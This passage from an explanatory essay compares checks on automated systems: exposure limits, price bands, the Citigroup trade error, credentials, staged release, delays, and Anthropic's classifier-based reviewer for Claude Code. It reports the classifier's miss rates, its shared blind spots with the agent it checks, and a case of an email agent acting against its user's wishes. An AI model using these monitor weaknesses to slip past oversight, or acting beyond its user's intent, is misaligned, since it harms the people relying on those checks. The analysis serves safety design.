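Cars that run the same software can also be repaired all at once. Rivers (2026) reports in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* that Waymo recalled its entire fleet of 4,488 driverless vehicles in November 2026. One recall covered cars that didn't stay stopped for police hand signals, and a software update had already corrected the fault on every car. No single update could correct the same mistake in 4,488 human drivers. But as the school buses suggest, a repair can also fail on every car.

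The other recall involved driving conditions in which the cars' advantage had not been measured. Waymo ran no driverless trips on freeways during the period that IIHS studied, and the researchers left freeways out, according to Auto Service World, a Canadian trade magazine. The company later expanded onto freeways, where its cars repeatedly entered lanes closed for construction. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports that California barred them from its freeways in November 2026 and that Waymo then stopped using freeways throughout the United States. Nobody was hurt in the closed lanes, but the 68% figure had never applied to freeways, so it was not evidence that the cars would be safe there.

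New conditions don't always remove the advantage. Atlanta has its own road layouts and traffic, so the effect there had to be measured, and the reduction in injuries was about as large as in Waymo's other cities.

### What the successful cases have in common

The insulin and aircraft systems have several things in common, which driverless taxis share only in part and the bail algorithm mostly lacks.

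| | Insulin system | Fighter aircraft | Driverless taxi | Bail algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Keep one number in a range | Avoid the ground | Drive anywhere in a mapped area | Predict what a person will do |
| Feedback | Within minutes to hours | Within seconds | Within seconds for most mistakes | After weeks or months, and only for people released |
| Tested range | Trials in particular groups of patients | Flight tests over mapped terrain | Millions of miles on city streets | Past cases in one city |
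| Limit on one action | A small dose, which later doses can offset | One brief manoeuvre | A single mistake can kill | A wrong decision can jail someone for months |
| The person | Asleep, busy or without the readings | Unconscious or distracted | Sometimes drunk, drowsy or distracted | Alert, but usually a worse predictor |

Fast feedback lets the system correct its own errors. If a dose is too small, the next reading shows it and the program gives more. A bail algorithm that wrongly recommends detention gets no such feedback, because no one can observe whether a person held in jail would have missed a court date.

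The last row affects both sides of the break-even condition. An unconscious pilot has a detection rate of zero, so removing his approval loses nothing, and waiting for it could kill him. The case for removing a bail judge, who is neither slow nor impaired, depends entirely on her false interventions. That case is weaker because removing judges would also remove the one in ten who improves on the algorithm.

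The refund software meets some of these conditions because its task is narrow and a single mistake costs £80. But it gets little feedback on overpayments, and the clerk is neither too slow nor impaired. The shop would have to measure her false intervention rate to know whether removing her reduces harm.

Summer Yue's email agent met fewer of these conditions. The task was broad, Yue was awake and knew which messages she wanted, and her real inbox was outside the range she had tested the agent on.

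## Checks that do not need a person to approve each action

A reviewer can catch mistakes, keep volume down to what she can review, and give people time to stop a failure. A company that removes her can recover some of these protections without having anyone approve each action, but most substitutes restore only one or two of them. A spending cap, for example, limits the money lost to wrong refunds but doesn't identify which refunds are wrong.

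### Limits on exposure

A limit on exposure restores the lost control over volume. In the United States, the Code of Federal Regulations' *17 CFR § 240.15c3–5* (2011), known as the market access rule, requires brokers to have controls that reject:

- orders that would take a customer, or the broker itself, over a total credit or capital limit fixed in advance
- orders that look like mistakes, because they duplicate earlier ones or because their price or size is out of range.

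A limit on the total paid out would stop the refund software from paying 6,000 wrong claims of £80, but a limit on the size of each refund wouldn't, because £80 is an ordinary refund.

The rule also applies to orders that people type in. The SEC staff's *Responses to Frequently Asked Questions Concerning Risk Management Controls* (2014) explains that a broker can rely on manual checks only if the whole order is handled manually, for example if a floor broker takes it by telephone, writes it on paper and trades it by hand. If any electronic system helps execute the order, the checks must be automated.

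Choosing the limit is the hardest part. SEC staff leave this to the broker's business judgement, but the broker must be able to show why it chose a limit and how that limit reduces its possible loss. FINRA, which oversees American brokers, lists common failures in *Market Access Rule*, including unreasonable limits and price controls that leave out some types of order. Its *Market Access Controls* describes a firm whose system blocked a customer only after accepting one more order that broke the limit. Brokers must review their controls every year, but the SEC found that Knight Capital had mostly listed its existing controls in its review instead of considering what would happen if its router malfunctioned.

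### Price bands

A price band blocks trades at extreme prices, whoever sends the orders. American exchanges introduced one such system, limit up-limit down, in 2013. For most large stocks, it prevents trades at prices more than 5% above or below the average of the previous five minutes. If the price stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading in that stock pauses for five minutes, which gives people time to find out what is happening.

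The band applies whether an error or bad news moves the price, so it also interrupts justified price changes. Many pauses at once can cause further problems. On 24 August 2015, nearly 1,300 pauses occurred in fewer than 500 stocks and funds, and traders had difficulty pricing funds when they couldn't trade the shares those funds held.

### Warnings and blocks at Citigroup

On 2 May 2022, automatic controls stopped most of a sale that a Citigroup trader in London had entered incorrectly. According to the FCA's *Final Notice* (2024), the trader wanted to sell a basket of European shares worth $58 million, but typed 58 million into the box for the number of units instead of the one for their value. Each unit was worth about $7,700, so the basket came to $444 billion.

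The trader checked the total, but the field showing it relied on a data feed that had failed. The software substituted a price of −1, so the field showed −58,000,000, which looked right.

A pop-up then listed 711 warnings, with only 18 visible at a time. The *Final Notice* (2024) from the PRA, Britain's other financial regulator, counts 65 of them as hard blocks, which a trader can't override. The rest were soft blocks, and the trader overrode them all without scrolling down.

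| Check | Could the trader dismiss it? | What it stopped |
|---|---|---|
| 646 soft warnings | Yes | Nothing |
| A final confirmation showing $196 billion | Yes | Nothing |
| Limits of $2 billion and 200 million shares for each stock | No | $248 billion |
| Automatic suspensions after selling began | No | Most of another $163 billion |
| A limit on the whole basket, which the London desk didn't have | No | Would have stopped all $444 billion |

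The trading program also spread its sales over the day. The trader noticed the error and cancelled the order after 14 minutes. Citigroup had sold $1.4 billion of shares by then, and it lost $48 million.

The hard blocks clearly did better that morning, but one failure doesn't show how often soft warnings work. When a trader heeds a warning, there is no incident for a regulator to investigate. These warnings were also unusually poor. The one that should have given the basket's total value said instead that the data needed to calculate it was missing.

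Some of the hard limits were too loose. Citigroup later cut the $2 billion limit for each stock to $250 million. In March 2020, when markets were volatile, it had also raised the price movement that triggered a suspension from 5% to 15%, and it hadn't reviewed that threshold since. The New York desk had limited the size of whole baskets since 2013, but London had no such limit until 11 days after the error. London's limit of $4 billion would still allow a basket almost 70 times as large as the trader intended. Warnings remain useful for mistakes below the limit.

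The people monitoring the trades helped less than the automatic controls. One team failed to pass on 284 alerts about the large orders. Another sent an email 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled the orders.

### Credentials for a single task

A narrow credential limits what a mistake can affect. The shop could give its refund agent a token that allows refunds only to the card used for the purchase, up to the original price, and expires at the end of the day. The payment service would then refuse to send money to a stranger, however many requests the agent made.

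Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) discuss such credentials in the Singapore Consensus, a report on AI safety research with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. They describe a growing preference for agents that identify themselves as agents and prove what a user has authorised them to do, instead of acting as if they were the user. They also point out that an agent may outlive the session in which someone authorised it. Giving the credential an expiry time deals with this, though it can interrupt a long job.

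A credential fails as a check if it permits more than its owner realises, as PocketOS's did. Even a well-designed credential doesn't detect errors within its scope, so the refund agent could still send a refund to the right card even though the parcel had arrived.

### Staged release

A company can let software act alone on a small share of cases before extending it to the rest. This limits how many cases a fault can affect and gives people time to find it. If the refund software had handled only 1% of claims, the fault that led to 6,000 wrong refunds would have led to about 60.

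In July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to its customers' Windows computers without releasing it in stages. Microsoft estimated that about 8.5 million computers crashed. CrowdStrike promised to release such updates in stages.

A small trial works well for faults that affect everyone but can easily miss rare ones. If a fault affects a share q of cases, the chance that it appears at least once in a trial of n cases is:

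1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

A fault that affects one case in 1,000 has about a 10% chance of appearing in a trial of 100 cases and a 95% chance in a trial of 3,000, but somebody still has to recognise it.

Some faults also appear only at full scale. Summer Yue's agent worked well for weeks on a small inbox before failing on a larger one, and Waymo's system for asking people about dark traffic signals became overloaded only when the whole fleet needed it.

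### Delay and undo

A delay before an action becomes final gives people more time to stop a failure. In the formula for damage potential, it shortens the time the system does harm. If the delay is longer than the time someone takes to stop the system, the loss is zero. In the 45 minutes the clerk needed to stop the refund software, it sent 2,250 wrong refunds, which cost £180,000. A 30-minute delay would have reduced the loss to 750 refunds and £60,000, and an hour's delay would have prevented it.

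A delay works only if the failure is visible before the action takes effect. The clerk can notice an unusually long queue of refunds. But if she would learn of the fault only from customers' reactions, the delay would postpone both the harm and the warning.

Delays also inconvenience everyone whose case was decided correctly. British banks can hold a payment for up to an extra 72 hours, but only if they have reason to suspect fraud, so most customers don't wait.

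Undo repairs a mistake after the action has taken effect. To undo a deletion, a company needs a copy that the failing system can't reach. Gmail's "Undo" button for sent messages is a delay instead. Gmail can't retrieve an email once it is sent, so it waits up to 30 seconds before sending it.

### A second model as reviewer

Limits and delays don't identify which actions are wrong. A second automated reviewer can try to, and is fast enough to check every action. Anthropic built one for its coding agent, Claude Code. Users approved 93% of the agent's requests for permission, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, and the company worried that they had stopped reading them. In the new mode, a classifier built on one of its own Claude models replaces most of the requests:

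1. Actions that can't change anything, such as reading a file, go ahead. So do edits inside the project folder, because users can review them later through version control, which keeps earlier versions.
2. A fast filter checks the remaining actions and blocks anything doubtful.
3. The model reconsiders each blocked action more carefully and makes the final decision.
4. If the action stays blocked, the agent looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, a person has to decide.

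| Anthropic's test | Fast filter alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless actions blocked, out of 10,000 by its own staff's agents | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Dangerous actions missed, out of 52 from real sessions | 6.6% | 17% |
| Attempts to leak data missed, out of 1,000 artificial ones | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes nearly all the false alarms but lets more dangerous actions through. The 17% comes from only 52 actions, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%.

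Even with a false alarm rate of 0.4%, a classifier can stop more harmless actions than dangerous ones. If one action in 1,000 is dangerous, the classifier would stop about eight dangerous actions and 40 harmless ones out of 10,000. It may still be worth using, because the agent usually needs only one more attempt after a false alarm, while a company can lose its data if the classifier misses a deletion.

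In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had agreed to. A user who reads the request knows what she meant, so Anthropic accepts that the classifier may be worse than manual review for people who check every action carefully.

Few people seem to refuse dangerous commands when asked to approve them. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, each of whom received one approval request for a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it, while a classifier blocked 937 (89%) of the same commands. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more requests.

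The testers may have been less careful than developers protecting their own work, since nothing they approved could harm them. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in agents that run without interruption. But the gap is so wide that slightly more attentive testers would not have closed it.

Using both reviewers would have helped very little. The testers caught 15% of the commands that the classifier blocked, but only 6 (5%) of the 116 it missed. Together they would have caught 89.6%, compared with 89.0% for the classifier alone.

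Anthropic also looked at real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the classifier. Users chose which mode to use, so differences in their work may explain some of the gap. The company still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

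### Why two models can miss the same mistake

If an agent misunderstands something, a second model checking its actions may misunderstand it too. The two may have learned from much of the same text, and the same company may have trained both with similar methods. They may also have the same incomplete information.

A reviewing model's average miss rate can be misleading. Suppose the reviewing model misses 10% of mistakes in general but 40% of the kind a particular agent makes. Out of 100 mistakes by that agent, 40 get through, not 10.

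*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim et al., 2025) compared more than 350 models and found that on one set of test questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies. Answering test questions is different from reviewing an agent's actions, but the result suggests that using a reviewer model from another company may not prevent the reviewer and the agent from making the same mistakes.

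Anthropic's classifier missed more real mistakes than artificial ones, which could happen if it shared misunderstandings with the model it was checking. But the artificial cases all involved leaking data, so they may have been easier to recognise.

A company can make the second check more independent by changing the information it uses. Anthropic gives its classifier the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations, because those might persuade it to approve something dangerous. The classifier also doesn't see the results of earlier commands, so it can't tell whether the agent looked up a job number or invented it. A spending cap is even more independent because it doesn't depend on a model's judgement.

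### Approval for risky actions only

People may review actions better if they receive fewer requests. In the Singapore Consensus, Bengio and colleagues argue that nobody can approve every step of a long task. They recommend using an action's risk, reversibility and sensitivity to decide where a person must step in, and relaxing those requirements as the agent proves reliable. They cite a Singapore government framework that lists four triggers for approval: high-stakes decisions, irreversible actions, unusual behaviour, and limits set by the user.

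The reviewer, like the clerk who saw only the larger refunds, can then stop only the dangerous actions that reach her. If she received every request and stopped 13.6% of the dangerous ones, as the testers did, she would stop about 14 in 100. Suppose instead that the system sends her 90 of those 100 and few harmless requests, and her detection rate rises to 60%. She would then stop 54. If the system sent her only 25 of the 100, she would still stop 15 at that rate.

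It is less certain that her detection rate would rise. According to Anthropic, Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it proposes but only 3% of individual requests. This may mean they read plans more carefully, or just that a plan contains more to disagree with.

The sorting is difficult because it has to happen before anyone knows what will go wrong. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (Liu, Saxena and Asthana, 2026) scores each agent from 1 to 3 on twelve dimensions, including reversibility and how many people a failure could affect. A single 3 puts the agent in the highest tier, so low scores on other dimensions can't offset a serious risk. But the score applies to the whole agent, so the refund agent would probably get a 3 for its authority to carry out transactions, whether it was paying £5 or £5,000.

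Sorting by type of action is more precise, but the same action can be harmless or disastrous depending on the circumstances. A command that discards unsaved changes does no damage if there are none, so Anthropic now gives its classifier the current state of the code before such a command runs. Actions that each do little harm can also add up. None of the 6,000 wrong refunds of £80 would have needed approval under a £100 threshold.

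### Human oversight under the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act doesn't generally require a person to approve each action. It applies to high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess claims for public benefits. Their makers must design them so that people can oversee them effectively, in a way that suits the system's risks, autonomy and setting. The overseers must be able to:

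- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it malfunctions
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the output, or override or reverse it
- interrupt the system so that it stops safely.

The article is stricter about systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, such as images of their faces. Nobody may act on a match until at least two qualified people have separately confirmed it, with exceptions for some police and border work.

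Article 14 requires effective oversight, so a stop button alone should not satisfy it if failures happen too fast for anyone to press the button. Regulators haven't yet had to decide such a case. The duties for high-risk systems were due to start in August 2026, but an amending law postponed them, The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). They now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in listed areas such as hiring and benefits, and from 2 August 2028 to those in regulated products such as medical devices.

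### Choosing checks for a refund agent

Suppose the refund agent normally pays £8,000 a day in refunds of up to £100, and £11,000 on its busiest day. The shop also gets about 20 larger claims a day. It could choose these settings:

| Check | Setting | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Cap on automatic refunds | £12,000 in any 24 hours | Slightly more than the busiest day |
| Approval threshold | A clerk approves anything over £100 | She has time to read 20 claims properly |
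| Cap on approved refunds | £10,000 in any 24 hours, which she can't override | She can make mistakes too |
| Delay | 24 hours before any money leaves | She checks the queue every morning |

Every Monday, the finance team also compares the refunds with the courier's delivery photographs, which neither the agent nor the clerk uses.

Without any checks, the fault would have led the agent to pay 6,000 wrong claims in two hours, costing the shop £480,000. With these settings, the agent reaches its cap within three minutes. If the clerk notices the next morning, she can cancel the refunds before any money leaves the shop's account.

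The settings make honest customers wait an extra day, and the cap will delay some of them further if a flooded depot causes a sudden rise in genuine claims. None of the settings helps customers whose claims the agent wrongly refuses, because a refusal doesn't count towards the cap. Those customers need a quick way to reach a clerk.

The shop could still lose a lot to a less obvious fault that stays just below both caps and looks normal on the clerk's screen. If the fault begins just after the finance team's Monday comparison, up to £22,000 a day could go out until the next one. The last day's refunds would still be waiting at that point, so the shop could lose at most six days' refunds, or £132,000. The loss would probably be smaller because genuine claims would use up part of both caps. A second comparison every Thursday would halve the maximum to £66,000. Halving the caps would do the same,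 but the agent would then run out of money for genuine refunds on an ordinary day.
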